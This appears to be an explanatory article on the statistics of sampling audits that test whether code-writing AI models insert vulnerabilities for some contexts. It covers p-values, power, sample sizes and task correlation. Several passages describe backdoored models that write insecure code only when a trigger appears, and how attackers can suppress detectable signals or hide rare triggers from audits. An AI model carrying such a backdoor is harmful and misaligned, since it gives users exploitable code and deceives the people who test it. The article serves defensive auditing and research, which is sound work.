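# Statistical power and multiple comparisons in sampling audits for vulnerabilities inserted by code models

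## What does a sampling audit for inserted vulnerabilities compare?

A sampling audit is a statistical test of an AI model that writes software. The auditor asks the model for many programs, varying a detail that should not affect the code, such as who the customer is. The auditor then compares how often the programs for each kind of customer contain a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. If vulnerabilities are more common for one kind of customer than chance would readily explain, the model is writing less safe code for that customer. A test that never varied the customer would have missed this difference.

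The question is most pressing for open-weight models, whose core parameters are public, so that anyone can download and run them (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). These parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to a prompt. Open-weight models are now close to the best closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, against 66.4% for Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5, according to a Chinese news report, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026).

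A company that downloads such a model has all of its parameters but cannot tell by inspecting them what the model will do. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, none of them labelled, and any one behaviour may depend on a great many of them at once. Such a model could therefore hide a backdoor, a behaviour that someone trains into it and that stays dormant until a particular feature, the trigger, appears in the input. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose when given a certain phrase. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally under almost all conditions, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

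Researchers have made some progress in finding triggers from the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared suspect models with the trusted models they were adapted from and recovered part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. But the models had only a few hundred million parameters, and the method needs the trusted original, which the buyer of a wholly new model does not have. It also failed completely when an attacker trained the model to suppress the statistic that reveals the trigger, and the backdoor still worked. For a class of networks much simpler than language models, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that an attacker can plant a backdoor without affecting any property of the model. Khilar points out that such proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly, and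 that backdoors installed by training on poisoned examples may be easier to find. Microsoft's scanner runs the model and searches for likely triggers, but it works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. It has more difficulty with open-ended insecure code, which can take a different form in every program. In all of these situations, an auditor can still sample the model's output and count the flaws, without access to the weights.

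### The parts of an audit

An audit starts from a list of coding tasks, which should allow both secure and insecure solutions. For example, one task might be to write a function that looks up a customer's orders by name. An insecure solution inserts the name directly into a database command, which lets an attacker enter a command instead of a name, while a secure solution passes the name separately from the command. A task such as adding two numbers is less suitable because it leaves little room for a security flaw.

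The auditor then writes a set of context conditions, each of which is wording added to the prompt that should not matter to the task, such as "for a toy maker". One condition adds nothing and serves as the baseline. The auditor gives the model every task under every condition, so that a difference between conditions cannot arise merely because one had harder tasks. The auditor also sends each prompt several times, because language models normally choose their words with some randomness and the same request can produce a safe program one time and a flawed one the next. A detector marks each returned program, called a completion, as vulnerable or not. The detector may be a program that scans code for known bad patterns, a checker written for the particular task, or another language model acting as judge.

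The following table uses invented counts for an audit with 50 tasks, three conditions and four completions per prompt, which gives 200 completions per condition.

| Context condition | Completions | Marked vulnerable | Vulnerability rate | Rise over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added (baseline) | 200 | 40 | 20% | – |
| "for a toy maker" | 200 | 43 | 21.5% | 1.5 points |
| "for a human rights group" | 200 | 56 | 28% | 8 points |

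The vulnerability rate is the share of completions that the detector marks, and the rise is a condition's rate minus the baseline rate. Rises are in percentage points, which are easy to confuse with relative increases. Going from 20% to 28% is a rise of 8 points and a relative increase of 40%. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a security company's audit of a Chinese open-weight model, describes an 8.2-point rise, from 19% to 27.2%, as an increase of almost 50%.

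### Reading the difference

The 8-point rise could be due to chance, since another 200 completions from each condition would give somewhat different counts. The auditor wants to compare the true rates, meaning the share of vulnerable programs that the model would produce in each condition if the sampling went on indefinitely. The null hypothesis is that the added context has no effect, so the true rate for the human rights group equals the true baseline rate and the gap in the table is due to chance.

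To test it, the auditor works out how large a gap luck tends to produce. If the two true rates are equal, the best estimate of the common rate pools both rows: 96 vulnerable completions out of 400, or 24%. The typical chance difference between two samples of 200, known as the standard error, is then

√(0.24 × 0.76 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.043,

or 4.3 points. The observed gap of 8 points is 1.87 times as large. By the usual normal approximation, a gap at least this wide in either direction would occur in about 6% of audits if the null hypothesis were true. That figure, 0.06, is the p-value. For the toy maker the same calculation gives about 0.71, so a gap of 1.5 points is entirely unremarkable. (The arithmetic treats the 200 completions as independent draws, although four of them share each task.)

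The p-value is the probability of data at least this uneven if the context is harmless. It is not the probability that the context is harmless, which would also require a prior estimate of how common harmful contexts are. By convention, many researchers report a finding when the p-value is below 0.05. The human rights group narrowly misses that threshold, but with 57 vulnerable completions instead of 56, the p-value would be 0.047 and the auditor would report a finding. A threshold is useful for setting how often an auditor raises a false alarm, but it is a poor guide to how much two audits on either side of it differ.

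A false positive is a reported rise when the true rates are equal. With a threshold of 0.05, this happens in about one in twenty comparisons where the rates are equal. A false negative is a failure to report a real rise. If the true rates are those in the table, 20% and 28%, an audit with 200 completions per condition would report the rise only about 47% of the time. This probability of reporting a real rise of a given size is the audit's power.

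Calling an audit "powerful" means little without naming the size of the rise it can detect. The audit in the table would almost certainly catch a rise of 30 points but would nearly always miss one of 2 points. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the surrounding code affects the security of what models write, estimates from a pilot run that it has 80% power to detect a difference of 5.6 points after correction for the number of comparisons. It therefore does not treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect. If an auditor reports "no significant difference" without such a figure, readers can't tell whether the model is safe or the sample was too small to detect a difference.

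### Why the baseline is noisy

Ordinary models sometimes write insecure code, so a single flaw is not suspicious by itself. How often their code is insecure depends so heavily on what the auditor asks for and how the auditor checks it that no general baseline exists for the comparison.

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, ran programs from 32 models against both functional tests and attacks. Among the newest flagship models from seven developers, 13% to 28% of each model's completions worked but were insecure. Yu and colleagues gave models the harder task of filling gaps in real software projects, at places where vulnerabilities had once occurred. With the usual methods of choosing which project code to show the model, 40% to 50% of completions worked but were exploitable. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, report a mean of 55.8%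 across seven models, on prompts chosen for their relevance to security.

These figures can't be used to rank the models, since the studies used different tasks and counted different things. Santos de Moura and colleagues count a program as insecure only if it works, whereas Blain and Noiseux count any program in which their analyser finds a flaw. Rates also vary widely within a single study. Blain and Noiseux found rates from 25% for cryptography to 87% for integer arithmetic. In the tests of Santos de Moura and colleagues, one mistake in checking digital signatures affected 73% of working Go programs and 4% of working Python programs, where the library that decodes the signed tokens does not run unless the programmer names the algorithm.

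An audit's baseline rate of flagged programs can depend as much on the choice of detector as on the choice of task. On the same 250 programs, Blain and Noiseux's analyser flagged 64.8%, while two widely used scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, together flagged 7.6%.

An audit has to measure its own baseline rather than rely on a published rate, using the same tasks and detector as its other conditions and preferably over the same period. Tasks that almost always produce a flaw use up completions without making the audit more sensitive, because their flaw rate has little room to rise. For example, Santos de Moura and colleagues found that nearly all models, in every language tested, fail to clean up text before writing it to a log, which lets an attacker forge entries.

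### Two patterns of insertion

In the invented table, the context makes ordinary flaws somewhat more common, but most completions remain sound. No single program can show this effect, because the model makes the same mistakes in the baseline condition. Only the rate differs, so an auditor needs many completions per condition to detect the difference.

A rise of this kind can be real without anyone having intended it, because a prompt's wording can greatly change the code a model writes. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) wrote each task at four levels of clarity, none of which mentioned security. The share of programs with faulty access control rose from 13.6% with the clearest prompts to 49.8% with the vaguest. Yu and colleagues found that adding one existing piece of insecure project code to the prompt raised the share of working but exploitable programs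 by 6.3 points, even when the model could also see the correct safeguard. So a context condition should change as little as possible besides the fact under test. If the human rights group's prompt is also vaguer about the task, the audit may be measuring the effect of vagueness.

In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) deliberately planted a backdoor in a small open-weight model by training it to write vulnerable code whenever the prompt indicated that its output would pass to other AI agents. Without that indication, the model inserted a vulnerability in 0 of 108 trials. With it, the model inserted one in 105 of 108 trials when the prompt also promised human review, and in at or near 108 of 108 when it did not. A backdoored model's activation rate is the share of completions in which it inserts a vulnerability when its trigger is present. Here the rate was close to 100%.

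An auditor who has the right trigger needs very few completions to detect an activation rate like that. Suppose five different tasks have an average baseline rate of 20%. Without a backdoor, the chance that all five completions are vulnerable is at most 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Finding the trigger is harder. If it appears in one of every 200 prompts the auditor sends, and always works, it raises the overall vulnerability rate from 20% to 20.4%, a difference too small to detect in an audit of practical size. The search is easier when a fragment of the trigger is enough to set off the behaviour, as Microsoft found in most of the backdoored models it examined.

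The two patterns therefore require different ways of dividing a fixed number of completions. With 5,000 completions, an auditor can compare one suspected context with the baseline, using 2,500 completions for each. This would almost always detect a rise in the vulnerability rate from 20% to 28%, but it would leave every other context untested. The auditor could instead sample a thousand contexts five times each. That design would expose a near-certain backdoor if its trigger were among the thousand, but it would rarely detect the modest rise, since five completions contain on average 1.0 vulnerable program at the lower rate and 1.4 at the higher rate.

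## How many completions does it take to detect a given rise?

With 200 completions per condition, the invented audit had only a 47% chance of reporting a real rise from 20% to 28%. To avoid such a low chance of detection, an auditor can decide before sampling which rise is worth detecting and how reliably, then calculate how many completions each condition needs. The standard calculation again treats completions as independent draws, so a real audit that repeats its tasks has to adjust the count.

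### The formula

*Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) lists four inputs for a sample-size calculation in medical trials: the false-positive rate, the power, the smallest difference that matters and the variability of the outcome. When each outcome is either "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", the rates determine the variability, so the auditor estimates the baseline rate instead.

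Let p₀ be the true baseline rate, p₁ the true rate under the context condition, p̄ the average of the two, and n the number of completions in each condition. If the context has no effect, the difference between the observed rates scatters around zero with a standard error of √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n). In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the difference is significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because 5% of a normal distribution lies beyond that distance in the two tails combined.

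If the context does raise the rate, the observed difference scatters around p₁ − p₀ instead, with a slightly different standard error, √((p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))/n). For the audit to report the rise 80% of the time, 80% of this second bell curve must lie above the reporting threshold. That happens when the centre of the curve is 0.842 standard errors above the threshold. The true rise therefore has to equal 1.96 standard errors of the first kind plus 0.842 of the second. Solving for n gives

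n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

Take the two rates that CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1, 19% and 27.2%. Their average is 23.1%, and the rise is 0.082. The first square root is √(2 × 0.231 × 0.769) = 0.5961, and the second is √(0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) = 0.5932. So

n = (1.96 × 0.5961 + 0.842 × 0.5932)² / 0.082² ≈ 2.78 / 0.00672 ≈ 414.

The auditor needs about 414 completions in each condition, or 828 in total. At that sample size, the test detects any observed rise above about 5.7 points. The true rise of 8.2 points is 2.5 points above this threshold, so the observed rise will exceed the threshold in four audits out of five.

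Published formulas differ slightly. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, use the second square root in both places, which gives 411 here. The difference is negligible compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. The version above gives 796 responses per condition to distinguish 50% from 57%, which matches the planned sample size in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a study of flattery by chatbots.

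### Choosing the inputs

Like the 5% significance level, 80% power is a convention. Naqvi and colleagues trace it to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who treated a false positive as about four times as serious as a missed effect and proposed this as a default for behavioural research. That weighting is harder to defend in a security audit, where a false alarm may require only a second round of sampling, while a missed effect leaves a company using a model that writes unsafe code for some of its customers. In the worked case, raising the power to 90% increases the number of completions needed per condition from 414 to 554. Tightening the significance level to 1% while keeping power at 80% increases it to 616. An auditor who tests many contexts needs a stricter significance level like this to keep false findings rare.

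The number of completions needed depends most on the size of the rise the audit is designed to detect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating AI systems that write software, recommends planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision, rather than the difference the evaluator hopes to report. For a buyer, that might be the smallest rise that would lead it to stop using the model or pay for extra code review.

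Published rises tend to be too large, so an auditor who plans around one may take too few completions. Naqvi and colleagues explain that small studies reach significance mainly when chance has exaggerated the effect, and that journals prefer significant results. In the invented audit, with 200 completions per condition, only observed rises of about 8 points or more were significant, so if the true rise had been 5 points, any significant rise would have overstated it. An auditor who plans for 8.2 points and takes 414 completions per condition has only about 55% power if the true rise is 6 points.

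A mistake about the baseline matters less. Suppose a pilot of 100 completions gives a baseline rate of 19%. The 95% margin of error is almost 8 points either way, so the true baseline could be close to 27%. Detecting an 8.2-point rise from there would take 497 completions per condition, a fifth more than planned. Hickey and colleagues advise researchers who are unsure to calculate the count for several plausible scenarios and use the largest.

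### Small rises and low baselines

The table applies the formula to other rates, with a two-sided 5% level and 80% power throughout.

| Baseline rate | Rate under the context | Rise | Completions per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 29% | 10 points | 286 |
| 19% | 27.2% | 8.2 points | 414 |
| 19% | 24% | 5 points | 1,059 |
| 19% | 20% | 1 point | 24,641 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 point | 2,319 |

Halving the rise to be detected roughly quadruples the number of completions needed, because the auditor has to halve the standard error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of completions. In the table, going from a 10-point rise to a 5-point rise takes 3.7 times as many completions, slightly less than four, because a rate of 24% has a lower sampling variance than a rate of 29%.

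Coding agents, which work through a task in many steps, show the same pattern. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several of them repeatedly on a benchmark of 500 software problems. With the median run-to-run variation they measured, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. The runs still differed when they turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words, so an auditor cannot rely on that setting to remove the noise.

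The last two rows show the effect of the baseline. Detecting a 1-point rise takes about a tenth as many completions from a baseline of 1% as from 19%. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with rate p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.154 at 19% and 0.0099 at 1%. When flaws are rare, their count varies little from sample to sample, so a few extra are easier to detect. Detecting a 5-point rise takes 435 completions per condition from a baseline of 5%, 1,059 from 19% and 1,565 from 50%.

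An auditor can exploit this by choosing tasks that the model usually completes safely, but only if the context adds about as many percentage points to their rate as it does on other tasks. If the context multiplies the rate instead, a low baseline makes the effect harder to detect. Detecting a doubling from 19% to 38% takes 88 completions per condition, while detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% takes 2,319. An auditor therefore can't plan for "a 50% increase" without knowing the baseline rate. Naqvi and colleagues list planning on a relative instead of an absolute difference as a common mistake.

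### The minimum detectable rise

The budget often fixes the number of completions in advance. Solving the same formula for the rise then gives the minimum detectable rise, which is the smallest rise that an audit of that size detects with the stated power. With a baseline of 19% and 80% power, it is 25.8 percentage points for 50 completions per condition, 12.1 for 200, 5.2 for 1,000 and 2.2 for 5,000.

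Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes this calculation for tests of language models in general. When the number of questions is fixed, an evaluator can calculate the minimum detectable effect and use it to decide whether the test is worth running. In an example with plausible but invented figures, Miller finds that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes about 969 independent questions, and suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000.

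The minimum detectable rise is larger than the smallest observed rise that an audit would report. In the worked case, the minimum detectable rise is 8.2 points, but the threshold for reporting is 5.7, so an audit would report an observed rise of 6 points. If the true rise were 6 points, almost half of such audits would observe a rise below the threshold and not report it.

The minimum detectable rise is also useful after an audit because it depends on the sample size and the baseline, not on the observed difference. Some researchers instead put the observed difference into the power formula and report the result as "observed power". Naqvi and colleagues call this uninformative because it only restates the p-value.

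### One-sided and two-sided tests

A two-sided test can detect a difference in either direction, while a one-sided test detects only a rise. Because the one-sided test puts the whole 5% in the upper tail, its threshold is 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. In the worked case, this reduces the number of completions needed per condition by about a fifth, from 414 to 326.

An auditor who uses a one-sided test for a rise in the vulnerability rate gives up the right to report a fall. Such a test seems natural when the worry is that a context makes code less safe, but a fall can matter too. A model that wrote unusually careful code for one group of customers would be giving its other customers worse code.

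The auditor also has to choose the direction before seeing any results. In the invented audit, the human rights group's p-value of 0.06 would become 0.03 in a one-sided test, so an auditor who picked that test after seeing the counts would make a nonsignificant result significant. Someone who always tested in the direction of the observed difference would raise false alarms in about 10% of harmless comparisons, not 5%. Naqvi and colleagues treat two-sided tests as the default and expect researchers to justify using a one-sided test.

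### When the baseline is close to zero

Some audits count a specific flaw that the model almost never produces, such as a hard-coded password that opens every account. The bell curve then describes the counts poorly, because a count cannot fall below zero and may take only a handful of values. Suppose none of 100 baseline completions has the flaw, but 4 of 100 do under a context condition. The method used so far gives a p-value of 0.04.

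An exact test works with the possible counts directly. Fisher's exact test takes the four flawed completions as given and considers how they could have fallen between the two conditions. If the context does not matter, any four of the 200 completions are equally likely to be the flawed ones. The chance that all four come from the context condition is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.061.

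A result equally extreme in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.12, which is not significant at the 5% level. With samples of equal size and no flaws at baseline, the auditor needs at least six flawed completions under the context to reach that level with Fisher's test. If the context's true rate is 1%, the auditor needs about 790 completions per condition for an 80% chance of seeing six or more.

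Fisher's exact test keeps the false-positive rate at or below the stated level for any sample size, but it is conservative, so it misses some real differences. Unconditional exact tests, which do not treat the total number of flaws as fixed, offer the same guarantee and usually have more power.

Two flaw rates can be compared even when the baseline sample has no flaws. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* notes that zero events in one group and a moderate number in the other can be clear evidence of a difference, even though the ratio between the two rates is then zero or infinite. A large baseline sample makes this evidence much stronger. If 2,000 baseline completions have no flaws and 200 completions under a context have two, the p-value is 0.008, because each flaw would have only about a one in eleven chance of falling among those 200 if the context had no effect.

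An auditor who only wants to find one example of a flaw needs fewer completions than one who is comparing rates. If a flaw appears in a share p of completions, the chance that n completions contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1%, this chance drops below 5% at 299 completions, a figure that Kaur (2026) gives for safety tests in general in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. For a rate of 0.1%, it takes 2,995. These counts are useful when a single occurrence would be alarming in itself, but one example proves little if ordinary models also make the mistake now and then.

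The same expression gives an upper limit on the rate when no flaw appears. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), by finding the rate at which n clean results in a row would have a probability of just 5%. For more than about 30 observations, this is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they had not yet seen it.

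For example, Wang and Mannby's backdoored model inserted no vulnerabilities in 108 trials without its trigger. The true rate in those conditions could still be as high as 2.8% by the rule of three, or 2.7% by the exact calculation. Kaur applies the exact calculation to a set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model responds safely to all of them, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%.

Ruling out a rate is easier than distinguishing it from a slightly lower one. With 299 clean completions, an auditor can reject a rate of 1% at the 5% level. But that result is only about 4.5 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%. Kaur calculates that shifting the odds between the two rates by a factor of ten takes 458 clean completions.

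For still rarer failures, direct sampling takes too many completions. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested an alternative on models that had been trained to fail less often. They used the change this safety training had made to the models' word probabilities to make the failures common again, measured the higher rate and extrapolated back to the original one. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. The method requires the word probabilities from before and after the safety training, so an auditor who sees only finished programs cannot use it.

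### Sharing one baseline among many conditions

Most audits compare several contexts with the same baseline. Dividing completions equally among all conditions is then inefficient, because every comparison uses the baseline sample, while each context sample is used in only one.

With n₀ baseline completions and n in each of m context conditions, the squared standard error of each rise is roughly proportional to 1/n₀ + 1/n. One more baseline completion reduces the first term by about 1/n₀², and improves every comparison at once. Adding one completion to every context condition reduces the second term by about 1/n² but costs m completions. The best division makes the gain per completion equal, so that 1/n₀² = 1/(m n²), which gives

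n₀ = √m × n.

With 16 contexts, the baseline should get four times as many completions as each context. Out of 10,000 completions, that means 2,000 for the baseline and 500 for each context. An equal division would give each of the 17 conditions about 588. At a baseline rate of 19%, the unequal division reduces the minimum detectable rise from 6.8 percentage points to 5.7.

Charles Dunnett showed in 1955 that equal division is inefficient, and Chandereng, Wei and Chappell (2018), in *Imbalanced Randomization in Clinical Trials*, derived a formula for the best split. By their formula, equal division takes 11% more completions for the same precision with 4 contexts, 36% more with 16 and 67% more with 100. They also cover conditions whose outcomes vary by different amounts. If every context raised the rate from 19% to 27.2%, outcomes in the contexts would vary more than the baseline's, and the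 best ratio of baseline completions to completions per context would be about 3.5 instead of 4 with 16 contexts. An auditor rarely knows this in advance. For experimenters with no reason to expect one condition to be noisier than another, *When and How to Pilot* (2026) arrives at the same square-root split, which gives the baseline a share of 1/(1 + √m) for m contexts.

If a shared baseline happens to contain unusually few vulnerable completions, every context looks worse by comparison, so false findings tend to occur together. Nguyen, Hees and Hofner (2023), in *Platform Trials*, studied this in drug trials that compare several treatments with one control group. When all groups are the same size, the correlation between any two comparisons is 0.5, even if none of the treatments works. A larger baseline lowers the correlation, and the same formula gives 0.2 under the square-root rule with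 16 contexts. An auditor who sees all contexts rise by a similar amount should still suspect the baseline first, and a fresh baseline sample is an easy way to check.

### Software and current practice

Free software does these calculations. G*Power, a stand-alone program, handles comparisons of two proportions using the usual approximation, Fisher's exact test or an unconditional exact test, according to *Sample size determination and power analysis using the G*Power software*. The pwr package does the approximate calculation in the statistical language R. For language models, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that calculates the number of test items needed to detect a given gap, along with confidence intervals and significance tests.

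Evaluators often skip the power calculation. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-examined a series of studies that sent language models the same question repeatedly to see which brands they recommended. The studies used between 5 and 40 repetitions, chosen by budget or intuition. In simulations, five repetitions of a single prompt gave a power of 0.15 to 0.19, even for a large difference, and reaching 0.80 took 15 to 25 repetitions. These figures replace higher ones in the paper's first version that no code in the project had produced.

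Simulation is more flexible when a formula's assumptions fail. The auditor writes a program that generates simulated audits with a known rise, analyses each one as planned for the real data, and counts how often the analysis detects the rise. If it detects the rise in 800 of 1,000 simulated audits, the power is about 80%. The simulated data can include tasks of unequal difficulty, which the formula above ignores. Chandrahas's library offers a simple version in which the user sets how often the same item is easy or hard under both conditions.

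## How does repeating the same tasks change the count?

If a model always loads saved files in an unsafe way, sending it the same file-loading task five times produces five vulnerable completions but little more information than sending it once. So 50 tasks sent five times each yield 250 completions per condition, but not the 250 independent observations that the sample-size formula assumes. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, warns against treating repeated completions as independent, a mistake that the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named pseudoreplication.

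An audit measures the difference in vulnerability rates between two conditions that use the same tasks. The textbook correction for repeated observations can be badly wrong for this difference, although it works for a single rate.

### The design effect

The intra-task correlation, ρ, measures how similar completions of the same task are. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between the tasks' true flaw rates. If every task had the same rate, ρ would be 0. If each task produced a flaw either always or never, ρ would be 1, and a second completion of the same task would add no information.

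With k completions per task, the variance of the overall rate is larger than it would be for independent completions by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (k − 1) × ρ.

With five completions per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 250 completions are equivalent to about 83 independent ones. With 50 completions per task, the design effect is 25.5, and 2,500 completions are equivalent to only about 98 independent ones.

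Naqvi and colleagues give typical correlations of 0.01 to 0.10 for groups of students taught together. Repeated completions of the same coding task are far more correlated. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) tested whether naming an industry in the prompt changes the security of the code. Six of their nine tasks never produced a flagged program, while one produced a flagged program in all 25 baseline completions. The task rates they report imply a correlation of about 0.76. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that one family of curves describes how success rates vary across questions in many tests. Those curves imply a correlation of exactly 0.5, although the tests measured correctness, not security.

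### Why shared tasks change the calculation

The design effect suits trials in which each group receives only one treatment. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) discusses a trial of breastfeeding support that assigned whole midwifery teams to each arm. If one arm happens to get teams with higher breastfeeding rates, the difference can look like an effect of the support. The paper's check for such designs is that the number of groups per arm must exceed the sample size needed per arm with independent observations, multiplied by the correlation within groups. Detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% takes 414 independent completions per condition. If completions of the same task had a correlation of 0.5, an auditor who used different tasks in each condition would need more than 207 tasks per condition, however often the model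 repeated them.

When both conditions share their tasks, a hard task raises both rates, and its difficulty cancels when the auditor subtracts one from the other.

To see what remains, let aᵢ be the true baseline rate on task i and bᵢ the true rate under the context, so that the true rise on that task is bᵢ − aᵢ. The auditor collects k completions of the task in each condition and subtracts the observed rates. The result is the true rise plus sampling noise, and the noise has variance [aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) + bᵢ(1 − bᵢ)]/k. Let σ² be the average of the bracketed term over all tasks, and ω² the variance of the true rise from task to task. The observed rise on a randomly chosen task then has variance ω² + σ²/k, and the average over J tasks has variance

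(ω² + σ²/k) / J.

The variance has no separate term for the spread of the baseline rates. If the context adds five percentage points to every task's rate, ω is zero, even if some tasks start at 2% and others at 90%. Raudenbush and Liu (2000), in *Statistical Power and Optimal Design for Multisite Randomized Trials*, give this variance for experiments repeated at many sites, and Miller gives it for two language models answering the same questions.

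### An example with 50 tasks

Suppose the average rates are again 19% and 27.2%, with an intra-task correlation of 0.5 in each condition. Half of each condition's variance then lies within tasks, and the two within-task variances add up to σ² = 0.077 + 0.099 = 0.176. Suppose also that the context raises the rate by 20.5 points on two-fifths of tasks and has no effect on the others. The rise then averages 8.2 points across tasks, with a standard deviation ω of about 10 points.

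With 5 completions per task, the standard error of the average rise is √((0.010 + 0.176/5)/50) = 0.030, or 3.0 points. With 50, it is 1.6 points. The table compares these figures with two other calculations for the same number of completions.

| Calculation | Standard error, 5 per task | Standard error, 50 per task |
|---|---|---|
| All completions independent | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Design effect, as if each condition had its own tasks | 6.5 points | 6.0 points |
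| Paired by task | 3.0 points | 1.6 points |

Applying the design effect gives a standard error at least twice the true one in both columns. Ignoring the tasks gives a standard error that is too large with 5 completions per task and too small with 50. In this example, the change happens at about 18 completions per task, where the precision gained from pairing equals the precision lost because the rise varies between tasks.

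Medical statisticians have mostly warned about analyses that are too cautious. Kahan (2014), in *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome*, calculates that a trial planned for 80% power loses 12.1 percentage points if the analysis ignores differences between hospitals when outcomes within a hospital have a correlation of 0.25. An auditor who sends each task hundreds of times has more reason to worry that the analysis is not cautious enough.

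### The floor

The minimum detectable rise at 80% power is about 2.8 standard errors. In the example, it falls from 8.4 points with 5 completions per task to 4.6 with 50. Even unlimited completions would leave it at 4.0, because σ²/k shrinks towards zero while ω²/J does not change. The auditor would then know the rise on these 50 tasks almost exactly, but another 50 tasks would have a somewhat different average rise.

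Only more tasks can lower this floor. If the auditor divided the same 2,500 completions per condition among 500 tasks, sending each five times, the minimum detectable rise would be 2.7 points. Raudenbush and Liu show the same pattern for experiments at several sites. With four sites, power levelled off below 100% however many people took part at each, but with 20 people per site, it approached 100% as the number of sites grew.

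The next table gives the number of tasks needed to detect the 8.2-point rise with 80% power, keeping the other assumptions of the example.

| Completions per task in each condition | Tasks needed | Completions per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 218 | 218 |
| 5 | 53 | 265 |
| 20 | 22 | 440 |
| 50 | 16 | 800 |

(An auditor with only 20 or so tasks should add about two more, because so few tasks give an imprecise estimate of how much the rise varies.)

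If new tasks cost nothing, one completion per task is the most efficient choice. But someone has to write and check each task, and often build a detector for it. If preparing a task costs as much as C completions, the variance for a given budget is smallest when

k = (σ/ω) × √(C/2),

which is Raudenbush and Liu's rule for dividing a budget between sites and participants, rewritten for an audit. In the example, the best number is about 9 completions per task when a task costs as much as 10 completions, and about 30 when it costs as much as 100.

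Published advice on repeating tasks differs because it concerns different quantities. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and therefore added questions first. That result concerns a single score, in which differences in question difficulty do not cancel out. Wang studied differences between pairs of models and found that randomness in the answers usually outweighed variation between questions, so repetition helped greatly. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for significance in an unpaired comparison. Either pairing or averaging repeated answers reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4. An audit also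 measures differences, but nobody knows in advance how much a context's effect varies from task to task.

A pilot can estimate this variation if it includes at least two completions per task in each condition. The auditor calculates the variance of the observed rises across tasks and subtracts the part due to sampling noise, σ²/k. Skipping the subtraction exaggerates the variation. In the example, with 5 completions per task, the standard deviation would be about 21 points for the observed rises, compared with 10 for the true rises.

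A pilot can also show where repetition is wasted. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) calculate margins of error using disagreements between runs on the same task, so the margins are narrower when the runs mostly agree. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the method narrowed the margin of error for a model's score by a median of 30.6% compared with random sampling, for the same 1,100 outputs.

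Miller advises against making completions agree by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test, and can turn noise that repetition would remove into variation between tasks, which repetition cannot remove. In one of Miller's examples, removing the randomness triples the variance between questions.

### When the floor disappears

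The floor exists because the auditor treats the 50 tasks as a sample and wants to generalise to the larger set. If the claim concerns only the tasks tested, ω² drops out and the variance of the average rise is σ²/(kJ). In the example, the minimum detectable rise is then 7.4 points with 5 completions per task and 2.3 with 50, and it keeps falling with more completions. Wang compares this case to a driving test with a published list of questions, where a candidate's performance on other questions doesn't matter.

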